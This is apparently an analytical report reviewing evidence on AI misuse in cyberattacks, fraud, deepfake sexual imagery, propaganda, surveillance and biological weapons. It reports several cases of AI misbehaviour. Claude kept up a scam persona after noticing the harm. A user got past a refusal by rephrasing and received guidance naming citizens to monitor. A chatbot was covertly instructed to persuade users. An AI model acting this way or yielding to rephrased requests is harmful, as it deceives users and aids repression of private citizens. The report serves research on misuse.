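Figures on actual attacks are harder to interpret. Otto reports that Google counted 22 zero-days exploited in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of 8 per month in 2025. AI may well have caused some of the increase, but the count does not show who or what found each flaw, and one month is a short period. The number of attempts can also mislead. After the makers of a widely used programming language fixed two flaws in October, hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared online within days,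 but most did not work.

Loss figures rarely record whether the criminal used AI, and victims often cannot tell. In 2024, people reported $16.6 billion in losses from internet crime to the FBI, a third more than in 2023, but most of that was fraud. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that payments to ransomware gangs fell by 35% in the same year, to about $814 million. It attributed the fall to police action and more victims refusing to pay. These figures predate the AI-run intrusions, so they cannot be used to measure the effect of those intrusions. They show that losses can move in opposite directions for reasons unrelated to AI, which makes AI's contribution hard to isolate in later years too.

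### Can novices now do it?

The research organisation RAND ran a controlled trial of uplift for the British institute between September 2025 and January 2026. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* that 157 people with different levels of skill attempted three simulated attacks, each a chain of tasks. Half had access to leading AI models of 2025 and half did not.

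AI made less difference than the threat reports might suggest. On the easiest attack, it raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster.

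Most of these differences were not statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain them. In a hypothetical trial of 40 novices with AI and 40 without, where about half of each group would finish anyway, chance alone would often produce a gap of 10 percentage points and occasionally one of more than 20. The trial's results are therefore consistent with AI giving novices a fairly large benefit or none.

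AI helped novices most with the first tasks in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues interpret this to mean that AI helped novices get started, by giving them basic knowledge or motivation, rather than improving their performance throughout. Safeguards also hindered the people using AI. Half of them had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those refused had to follow up at least three times. They might have gained more from a model without such refusals.

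The models used in the trial were soon outdated. In a follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to AI agents running on Claude models publicly available in April 2026. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, including those that people had failed to complete in eight hours with a chatbot's help. Solving all the challenges cost less than $20 in total. The researchers gave simple instructions that required no real knowledge of hacking, and otherwise only restarted the agents when they got stuck.

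Sperisen and colleagues conclude that novices can probably use such agents to break into many systems that lack the latest fixes, or will be able to very soon. That is plausible, but it goes beyond what they tested. Experienced researchers, not novices, ran the agents. In at least one case, a model benefited from progress that a different model had already made on the same target. Nobody was defending the simulated systems, whereas a real company might notice the intruder, increasingly by using AI of its own. Sperisen and colleagues recommend that future tests include active defenders.

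In a competition run by Hack The Box, a company that sells security training, AI seemed to help skilled teams more than novices. According to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Among the elite teams, those with AI completed up to 4.1 times as many tasks, while less skilled teams with AI had weaker results. The teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so those that did may have differed in other ways. Still, the pattern is the opposite of that in the RAND trial, where novices seemed to gain more.

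The results may be consistent if the benefit depends on how much guidance the AI needs. Novices in the RAND trial got help with the first steps but could not tell a chatbot how to finish a hard attack, while an expert directing several agents can make better use of their output. If an agent can carry out the whole attack from a simple instruction, as in the April test, the user's skill matters much less. A new trial could test this by giving novices the newer agents and a defended network to attack.

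## What has AI changed in fraud and sexual abuse imagery?

Fraud and faked sexual images affect far more ordinary people than break-ins at ministries and drone makers do. AI has made it easier to impersonate someone in a phone call, a video or months of messages, and to turn an everyday photograph into a sexual image. There is stronger evidence of growth in sexual images, especially of children, than in fraud, where losses were already rising fast before ChatGPT appeared.

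### Confidence tricks with better imitations

A confidence trick works if the victim trusts somebody and pays before checking. AI mainly improves the imitation that wins this trust. Fraudsters can use it to clone a relative's voice, make a celebrity appear to endorse an investment scheme, or keep up an affectionate correspondence with a victim.

The faked video call at the engineering firm Arup is one of the best-documented large cases of fraud using AI. In January 2024, an employee in Hong Kong received a message about a secret transaction, supposedly from the firm's chief financial officer. The employee suspected a fraud, but then joined a video call with what looked like the finance chief and several colleagues, all of them faked. The employee made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million, or about $25 million.

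In February 2025, callers who sounded like Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, asked several wealthy Italians for money to free kidnapped journalists. Massimo Moratti, a former owner of the football club Inter Milan, sent almost €1 million, which police later traced to a Dutch account and froze. The evidence that AI was involved is weaker here, since it rests largely on how convincing the voice was.

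A French woman lost €830,000 to people who posed as the actor Brad Pitt for more than a year and sent her AI-generated pictures of him in hospital. When she told her story on television in January 2025, many viewers mocked the pictures as obvious fakes. The months of loving messages may have deceived her more than the images did.

A large loss does not by itself show that AI made a fraud more effective. Between 2013 and 2015, Evaldas Rimasauskas, a Lithuanian man, took more than $120 million from Google and Facebook using forged invoices and ordinary emails. The Arup case is better evidence of what AI adds, because the employee had doubts about the message and the video call removed them.

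### The fake dating apps

In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic describes a dating scam that relied more on scale than on any single convincing fake. A Chinese app studio used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and play most of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 invented characters talked to at least 25,000 people. The studio targeted Americans, who bought coins in the app to pay for matches and messages.

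About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid by the task. They made the live video calls that Claude could not, which helped convince customers that the other profiles were real too. Another company's AI model suggested replies for these workers to send.

Claude handled about 2.36 million messages in the two weeks. At a hypothetical but fairly generous rate of 600 messages per person per day, the studio would have needed about 280 full-time writers to do the same. In the romance scams that Gressel and colleagues studied, senior staff have to talk each victim into a large payment. This scheme avoided that bottleneck because the conversation itself was the product, so every message could bring in a little money.

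The deception was hard to spot from inside a conversation because the studio's instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-playing companion. Anthropic found a few exchanges in which Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character, including some with users who had disclosed a serious illness. The case is good evidence of how much scam labour AI can replace, but Anthropic gives no figure for the money lost, so there is little evidence of how much harm each customer suffered.

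### What the FBI counts as AI-related

The most detailed official figures come from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Of roughly a million complaints in 2025, 22,364 (2.2%) were AI-related. They accounted for $893 million (4.3%) of the $20.9 billion in reported losses.

| Type of crime | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | Share of all losses from that crime |
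|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | 574 | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and family emergency scams | 626 | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Employment fraud | 691 | $13 million | 3.5% |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $3 million | 2.4% |

In business email compromise, criminals pose as a manager or supplier to redirect a company's payments. The table leaves out the smaller categories, and the FBI's breakdown by type covers only about 13,500 of the AI-related complaints. Even so, investment fraud accounted for at least 71% of all AI-related losses. "Distress" scams, in which a caller may use a cloned voice to pose as a relative in trouble, get a lot of attention but accounted for only a little over $5 million in losses.

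The FBI counts a complaint as AI-related if the information in it refers to AI. It will therefore miss cases in which the victim never realises that a chatbot wrote the messages. It may well also count complaints about fake "AI trading" schemes in which the criminals used no AI. The FBI does not estimate how common either error is.

The FBI argues that the gap between $632 million in AI-related investment losses and more than $8 billion in all investment losses shows that many victims do not realise how far AI was involved. Some surely don't, but the gap would also exist if most investment scams used no AI, so it cannot show how many were unaware.

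European and British figures are less specific. Europol, the European Union's police agency, warned in its 2025 assessment of organised crime that AI was making fraud easier to scale up, but did not estimate the resulting losses. UK Finance, which represents British banks, reported that criminals stole £1.17 billion through payment fraud in 2024, about the same as in 2023. That headline total does not separate frauds that used AI from those that did not.

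### How well people spot fakes

People are poor at recognising synthetic voices and images, even when researchers warn them to expect some. In *Warning: Humans cannot reliably detect speech deepfakes* (2023), Kimberly Mai and colleagues played 529 people real and synthetic speech in English or Mandarin. Listeners identified the fakes 73% of the time, and hearing examples beforehand helped only slightly.

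Voice cloning has improved since. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid tested clones made with a newer commercial system. Participants judged a real voice and its clone to be the same person about 80% of the time. When asked whether a single clip was real, they recognised the clones as AI only about 60% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

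Results for faces are worse. In a 2022 experiment by Sophie Nightingale and Farid, 315 people tried to tell real faces from synthetic ones and were right 48% of the time. A second group, given training and feedback, reached 59%. A 2024 review by Alexander Diel and colleagues combined 56 papers with more than 86,000 participants and found an average accuracy of about 56% across voices, images, video and text. The margin of error included the accuracy expected from guessing.

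Participants in these experiments knew that some items were fake and could concentrate on looking for flaws, which made detection easier than it is for a frightened parent on the phone who has no warning that the voice may be fake. But most participants were judging strangers, whereas a parent has the advantage of knowing the child's voice well.

Even fairly good listeners would struggle to pick out fake calls, because most calls are genuine. Suppose 10 calls in 1,000 are fake, and a listener catches 73% of the fakes but suspects 27% of the genuine calls. The listener would catch about 7 fakes and wrongly suspect about 267 real callers. Ringing back on a known number is a better test than listening for an odd voice, because it works however good the imitation is.

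### Sexual images of adults and schoolchildren

Long before AI, people could make fake sexual pictures with image-editing software, but it took some skill and time. Newer AI tools require almost none of either, which has clearly made it easier for novices to produce these pictures. It has been harder to show in trials that AI helps novices hack computers.

The broadest survey of adults, *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (2024) by Rebecca Umbach and colleagues, covered more than 16,000 people in ten countries, including the United States, Mexico, Poland and South Korea. Of the respondents, 2.2% said someone had made synthetic intimate images of them without their consent, and 1.8% admitted to doing something similar.

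With a sample this large, chance alone would shift the 2.2% by only about 0.2 percentage points. Other errors could be larger. Some victims do not know the images exist, which makes the figure too low. Careless answers push it up. If 1% of respondents ticked "yes" without reading the question properly, they would make up almost half of the apparent victims. The survey gives a single measurement from before 2024, so it cannot show a trend.

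Two American surveys suggest that the problem is fairly common in schools. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, surveyed roughly 1,300 high-school students on the 2023–24 school year, and 15% had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school. Hundreds of students can hear about the same image, so this figure doesn't measure how many were victims. Thorn, a charity that develops technology against child abuse, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 and reported in 2025 that 6% had been targets and 13% knew another young person who had been.

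The culprits are often classmates. In the Spanish town of Almendralejo, more than 20 girls discovered in 2023 that boys they knew had circulated fake nude images of them, and a youth court later put 15 schoolchildren on probation. In South Korea, police recorded about 1,200 cases of sexual deepfakes in 2024, up from 180 in 2023, and most of the suspects they caught were teenagers. A national scandal in August 2024 encouraged victims to come forward and police to investigate, so the number of offences probably rose by less than the number of recorded cases.

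Blackmailers can use such fakes to threaten people who never sent anyone an intimate picture. The FBI received more than 75,000 submissions about sexual extortion in 2025 but does not say how many involved fakes.

### Child sexual abuse material

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and has it removed, publishes the longest-running figures on AI-generated abuse material. *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports that IWF analysts identified 8,029 realistic AI images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, 14% more than in 2024.

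That modest rise came with a large shift from still images to video. Analysts found 3,443 AI videos in 2025, compared with 13 the year before. If the total rose by 14%, the number of still images must have fallen from roughly 7,000 to about 4,500. Analysts placed 65% of the AI videos in the most serious category under British law, compared with 43% of the criminal videos made without AI.

Still images have since increased again. Pandey (2026) reports in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* that the IWF found 6,310 in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts recorded age and sex. The 40% rise is relative to an unusually low year, but if the second half of 2026 matches the first, the total will also be well above 2024's.

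AI material is still a small part of what the IWF deals with. The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) gives 491 reports containing realistic AI material in 2025, up from 193. The IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026) gives 312,030 reports of all kinds that the charity acted on that year, so AI appeared in about one report in 600. One report can contain a single image or a large collection, so the numbers of reports and images can grow at very different rates.

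These figures count what analysts found, so they could rise because analysts searched harder or in better places. That might explain a 14% rise, but it can hardly explain an increase from 13 videos to 3,443, which also coincided with a rapid improvement in video generators.

Children's own reports provide separate evidence. Report Remove, a service that the IWF runs with the helpline Childline, lets British under-18s ask for sexual images of themselves to be taken down. Since 2025 they have been able to say whether they think an image is fake. The IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) counts 420 reports of imagery that children said was fake in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Analysts confirmed that the material was illegal in 268 of the 420, but they relied on the child's word that it was fake, and the category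 includes images altered without AI. Some of the increase may come from more children learning about the service.

### The dispute over Grok

Most of the tools in these cases were obscure apps or open-weight models. In late December 2025, the same abuse appeared on Elon Musk's X, one of the world's largest social networks. Users began asking its chatbot, Grok, to sexualize photographs of women and, in some cases, children. Grok posted the results publicly, often in reply to the person in the photograph.

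Researchers quickly tried to measure the scale. Computer Weekly (2026) cites a study by AI Forensics of 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. AI Forensics classed 53% of the images as showing people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those people appeared to be women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had once sued, examined a sample of 20,000 images and estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Both studies included legal images, and the researchers generally could not tell who had consented, so these figures are not counts of crimes.

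Musk accused the British government of looking for an excuse to censor, and said that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. His critics put more of the responsibility on the company, which had built the tool and connected it to a huge audience. Both views can be right, because the users intended the harm but could not have done it so easily or so publicly without X's design.

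Within weeks, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and the European Commission opened a formal investigation. In Britain, the media regulator Ofcom (2026) began investigating X on 12 January. X then announced measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. According to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*, these included blocking such requests in countries where the images are illegal and limiting the account's image tools to paying subscribers. Requiring a subscription makes users easier to identify but does not stop determined users.

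Ofcom welcomed X's measures but continued its investigation. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* notes that Britain's data protection regulator opened another. That February, Ofcom confirmed in a reply to an information request, *Enforcement action against X (Twitter) under the Online Safety Act* (2026), that it had issued no contravention notice to X or to xAI, the company that developed Grok. In September, Ofcom warned technology firms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

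### Which harms have grown

Bengio and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that the use of AI for scams, blackmail and intimate images was well documented, but that there was still only limited systematic data on how common and severe these harms were. This is partly because many victims feel ashamed and some never learn what happened. AARP (2026), an American organisation for older people, thinks reported fraud losses are only a fraction of the real total. Incident databases do not fill the gap, because they mostly collect press stories.

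AI-generated videos of child abuse have certainly become more common. Fake sexual images of schoolchildren and adults have very probably increased too, since the tools are now easy to find and the Grok episode alone produced many such images. But nobody has repeated the ten-country survey, so the size of this increase is unknown.

Fraud has grown in the United States, but AI's share of the growth is mostly assumed. Losses reported to the FBI rose by 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, almost entirely before the release of ChatGPT. They rose by 21%, 33% and 26% in the next three years. AI may have kept losses rising when they would otherwise have levelled off, but the totals alone cannot show this. The FBI began labelling AI-related losses only in 2025, so there is no earlier figure for comparison. Even if these losses had been zero in 2024, the $893 million recorded in 2025 would account for only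 about a fifth of that year's increase.

Population surveys can count frauds that victims never reported. The Crime Survey for England and Wales, which interviews a sample of households, estimated 4.2 million frauds in the year to March 2025, 31% more than the year before. Victims had reported fewer than one in seven to the authorities. The survey does not show how many of the frauds involved AI, and adding a question would help only a little, because the victims of a convincing fake are the least likely to know that AI was used. Records that police seize from scam operations would be a more direct source, because they can show which tools the fraudsters used and how much each victim paid.

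## What has AI changed in propaganda and surveillance?

AI can now argue a political case in writing better than skilled people, and states and commercial firms use it to produce propaganda. There is still little evidence that this has changed public opinion on a large scale. AI has probably made more difference to surveillance, because how many people a government could monitor used to depend on how much its staff could read.

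### Can AI persuade people?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several groups of human persuaders. Each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI or a person, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The table shows how many points the human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a non-political chat.

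| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters who returned after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, had three weeks' notice and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Their coaching consisted of practice against the AI that had beaten them, but this did not clearly improve their results.

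AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it was only as persuasive as the coached debaters. Persuaders who made more factual claims tended to change opinions more, and inaccurate claims seemed to work about as well as accurate ones.

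AI also persuaded people to donate money. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the same charity.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect.

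Leading AI models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements in experiments with 19,145 people, according to *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026).

People in such experiments have already agreed to take part, whereas a real campaign has to get voters to listen. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested AI persuasion in a field experiment under more ordinary conditions.

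Researchers built a chatbot service and paid 3,160 registered voters in three American states to use it. For the first four weeks, the chatbot behaved normally. For the next eight, one group had a version with secret instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The others kept the normal version, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

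The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert argument would shift about 1% of the vote and the open conversation about 21%.

One reason for the small effect is that 40% of the covert group never encountered the subject. The secret instructions raised the share of people who heard at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If those people had moved as much as people did in the open conversation, the average effect would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18. The actual effect was about a fifth of that, so the message must also have been much weaker, because a chatbot that has to avoid suspicion can only mention the assigned side's case in passing.

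Even these brief mentions led people in the covert group to rate the chatbot as slightly more biased and made them slightly less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, not its training, so a determined company might achieve more. But the researchers also chose an issue on which opinions should be fairly easy to change.

### Do propagandists use it?

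Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes nine influence operations from countries including Russia, Iran and Kenya. It rates their reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One (content that stays within one community on one platform) to Category Six. Only one of the eight operations with a published rating was rated above Category Three.

An operation that Anthropic traced to LKM Company, a French advertising agency, used one Claude account to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. It sometimes rewrote the same story with opposite slants for different audiences, and its politics seemed to depend on who was paying. Most of the articles drew little visible response from real readers, and Anthropic rated the operation Category Two.

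In the operation that reached Category Four, a Russian-speaking operative in the Central African Republic used Claude to write pro-Russian scripts and posts for Radio Lengo Songo, an FM station. According to the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner, the Russian mercenary organisation Wagner had created the station in 2017, years before Claude existed. Claude made the content cheaper to produce, but the station already had listeners.

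OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a case that comes close to a controlled comparison of accounts with different numbers of followers. A user linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and six of them appeared on different accounts. One tweet got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while another got 57 views on an account with 827 followers.

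OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes a Russian campaign in Latin America that operated behind a fake research centre. OpenAI rated the campaign Category Five, the first it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Yet the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for a superior. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that they also used it to create fake leaked documents, but that much of the centre's published work was original research by local employees. Those employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

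### Has it changed elections?

The evidence from the 2024 elections is fairly reassuring. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* found that half of the uses of AI in a collection by the magazine WIRED were not deceptive, and argues that AI has not fundamentally changed political misinformation. A research centre at Britain's Alan Turing Institute found no evidence that AI-generated content had measurably altered the American presidential result, though it had little data.

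The most dramatic case that year was in Romania, where the Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the presidential election. Intelligence services had reported a coordinated TikTok campaign for the surprise winner, Călin Georgescu. But the published evidence concerned paid influencers and networks of accounts, and did not show that AI had determined the result.

Political parties used AI openly in the 2026 American congressional elections. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) describes an advertisement from the Republicans' Senate campaign committee in which the Democratic candidate James Talarico appears to make a speech he never filmed. The Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026) reports that campaigns used AI almost exclusively to attack opponents. Both articles appeared months before the vote, so they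 cannot show whether the advertisements worked.

The reach of propaganda is hard to measure because audience figures are easy to fake. In one of Anthropic's cases, a Turkish company built a platform to target Malaysian voters and ran about 1,000 fake accounts. One request was for a million artificial views for the prime minister's account. Operators may also exaggerate their success to whoever pays them.

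The effect on votes is even harder to measure, since voters see many messages and nobody can rerun an election without one of them. Small effects are also hard to detect in experiments. Velez and colleagues found a 1-point shift in the hypothetical vote among the 2,566 people who completed the final survey, but could not distinguish it from zero. A shift of that size could decide a close election, but a similar experiment would need roughly 37,000 people for an 80% chance of detecting it.

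Influence operations do not always aim for a large audience. OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* argues that likes and retweets are the wrong measure of Chinese operations. Its evidence comes from reports that a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement had the chatbot edit. The reports described "cyber special operations" involving at least hundreds of staff. One unit had made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them got over 300 shares or comments.

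That failed as mass propaganda, but the same programme also tried to silence individual dissidents. According to the user, operators spread a fake obituary of one dissident, Jie Lijian, and filed thousands of false complaints to get another's X account restricted. OpenAI found that X had restricted the account, but could not confirm why. Harassing people in this way requires finding and following them first.

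### The old limit on surveillance

Collecting information has long been easier than using it. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, could open letters and tap telephones, but somebody had to read the letters and listen to the calls. By 1989 it had about 91,000 full-time staff, or one for every 180 people in the country, and an even larger number of informers, yet it still could not watch everyone closely.

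Even before chatbots, computers loosened this limit by searching for keywords and matching faces. Language models go further because they can sort text by meaning in many languages. An Iranian unit described by Anthropic used Claude to help analyse 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition accounts to monitor. At ten seconds per tweet, one person would have needed almost 11 working weeks just to read them.

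AI can also replace translators and programmers. In one Chinese operation, a person who spoke no Arabic used Claude to talk with possible informants in Syrian dialect. Anthropic also reports that a Chinese unit gathering intelligence on religious groups once needed many teams of analysts and now has a single office, which produces thousands of investigations a month.

### Systems for finding dissidents

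The cases in Anthropic's report differ in how strong the evidence is about who was behind them and in how far they got.

| What the users worked on | Who was behind it | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| Phone interception across Mali | Probably an independent consultant working with the state intelligence service | In place on the customer's own computers |
| Tools for identifying and profiling Iranians | Two units linked to paramilitary and security bodies (high confidence) | At least one tool in use, collecting identities from social networks |
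| Reports on dissidents in China and abroad | Users linked to Chinese police and state security | Daily reports, and advice on controlling ten named citizens |
| Recruitment of informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria | A contractor for Chinese state security (low confidence) | Live conversations with targets, outcome unknown |
| Profiles of social media users in Iran and the Gulf | S2T, a commercial surveillance company, or someone acting for it | Pilot stage |

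The Malian system, Lakana 360, covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. It can write a dossier on any phone number and recognise a speaker who changes SIM cards. The consultant used Claude to design and write the software. The system runs on local AI models, so Anthropic could end Claude's help with the software but not switch the system off.

In one of the Chinese cases, Claude refused to produce a report on suppressing unrest, but the user rephrased the request and got guidance that named ten private citizens. The guidance recommended questioning or closely monitoring some of them and stopping others from petitioning the authorities. Separately, a local security bureau asked for the route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver.

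Outsiders can check only some of this. In 2023, the journalism network Forbidden Stories had used a leaked brochure to describe a similar S2T product, which supports Anthropic's account. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) mentions a related case, in which Chinese government entities asked ChatGPT to help draft a proposal for tracking the travel of people they classed as Uyghur-related and high-risk.

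There is less evidence of what happened to the people under surveillance. One Iranian unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 people in a year, but Anthropic does not trace any arrests to the tools in the table. Such systems may also make many mistakes. Software that scanned 25 million SIM cards and wrongly flagged one in a thousand would produce 25,000 false alarms. Officers would still have to question or follow the owners, so labour could again limit surveillance at that stage. However, a government that wants to frighten people may not mind the errors.

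### Is lawful state surveillance misuse?

A government accused of misusing AI could not defend all of these cases by saying that its own laws allow the surveillance. Malian law requires a court order before the authorities can obtain certain records, and the consultant designed Lakana 360 to get round that rule. Chinese law does not make it lawful to spy on protesters in Canada. The defence is more relevant when police follow people inside their own country and obey its laws.

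The main argument for still calling this misuse is that, in a dictatorship, the people who order the surveillance also control the law, so they can make it legal. International law sets a separate standard. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights prohibits "arbitrary or unlawful" interference with privacy, and the UN committee that oversees the treaty said in 1988 that interference can be arbitrary even when national law permits it. Iran and Mali have ratified the treaty. China has signed but not ratified it.

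On the other side, governments have good reasons for some surveillance, such as finding kidnappers or preventing bombings. In a democracy, elected lawmakers and independent courts are responsible for setting its limits. If an AI company applies stricter limits of its own, unelected people are making public policy. The American government made a related argument in its dispute with Anthropic over the Pentagon's use of Claude.

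Companies may also apply the label selectively. Anthropic's state-linked surveillance cases come from China, Iran and West Africa, and OpenAI says its mission includes building "democratic AI". Both companies are American and may scrutinize their country's rivals more closely. But both bar users in China, and Anthropic bars those in Iran, so many of these customers were breaking the rules just by using the service.

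Even in a democracy, courts can take years to establish whether surveillance is lawful. From 2006, a secret American court repeatedly approved the bulk collection of telephone records. Edward Snowden's leak revealed the programme in 2013, and two years later a federal appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised it.

A reasonable test for misuse would consider the purpose of the surveillance and who can stop it. Tracking people because they peacefully oppose the government is deliberate harm, and therefore misuse, even if local law allows it. Following a murder suspect under a warrant that an independent judge could have refused is not misuse. Court-approved bulk monitoring for security is harder to classify, because people disagree about how much privacy to give up for safety.

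### Attention and labour

A propagandist who can generate unlimited text for free still has to compete for attention. In one week of September 2026, only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, according to figures that Velez and colleagues cite. Surveillance doesn't need its targets' attention, and usually works better without it. Its main limit was the labour of reading and sorting, which AI has greatly reduced.

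The limit on propaganda could weaken if people began regularly asking chatbots how to vote. A company that wanted to influence them would already have their attention, and its chatbot could argue at length without changing the subject.

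## Does AI help people make weapons?

Propaganda and surveillance consist largely of writing and reading, which AI can do by itself, but making a weapon also requires materials and practical work. AI now greatly improves untrained people's answers to hard biology questions. But in the largest laboratory trial so far, which used models from mid-2025, AI did not make such people measurably more likely to complete the practical work. Engineers working on conventional weapons have already used AI to write software for rockets and drones.

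### Why biology dominates the discussion

Biological weapons get the most attention because, as Joy warned in 2000, an organism can multiply, so a single release could in principle kill far more people than a bomb.

Biological attacks have been rare. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists and tried for years to make biological weapons, but apparently killed nobody with them. Its best-known attack, on the Tokyo subway in 1995, used a chemical weapon. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States, and the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at a government biodefence laboratory.

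Because there are so few cases, researchers disagree about what usually holds people back. A chatbot could remove the obstacle if people mainly lack information, but it may help much less if they lack materials or tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people pick up by doing a job. In the bottleneck formula, the disagreement is about how much of the work AI can speed up.

### What each kind of study can show

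Researchers have studied the question in three ways. In 2024, RAND and OpenAI each had people write attack plans, which experts then graded. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on difficult biology problems that they solved on a computer. Two other studies tested novices in a real laboratory: *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In all five studies, the comparison group had the internet but no AI.

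| Study | Participants | AI models | Result | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | 36 people in small teams | Two chatbots from 2023 | No clear difference in how workable the plans were | Very few teams |
| OpenAI | 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students | GPT-4 | Accuracy rose by 0.88 points out of 10 for biologists and 0.25 for students | Not statistically significant |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Mid-2025 models | 4.16 times as accurate with AI | 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87 |
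| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 novices | OpenAI's o1 | 3 of 5 succeeded at the first attempt with AI, 1 of 5 without | Too small to test for an effect |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Mid-2025 models | 5.2% completed the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without | AI could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or multiplied it by 2.6 |

The written exercises are now mostly of historical interest. They suggest that chatbots of the GPT-4 generation added little to what a search engine provides, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reaches the same conclusion. But a plan that impresses a grader may still fail in practice, and someone with a weak plan may improve it once they start work. Some RAND teams also had trouble with models that refused to answer, whereas OpenAI gave its participants a version that refused less.

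### Tests of knowledge

AI models have since overtaken specialists on some written tests. Chan and colleagues report that the best model answered 43.8% of the questions correctly on a test of practical problems in virology, compared with 22.1% for virologists answering questions in their own areas. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of the experts on such questions.

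These scores measure what a model knows. Zhang and colleagues tested how much of that knowledge novices could use, giving them up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. With AI, the novices outscored experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Also, just ten novices answered all the written questions, so a few people had a large influence on the results.

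The fourfold improvement is also a ratio, so it does not show how good the novices became. A rise from 5% to 21% is roughly fourfold, and so is a rise from 20% to 83%.

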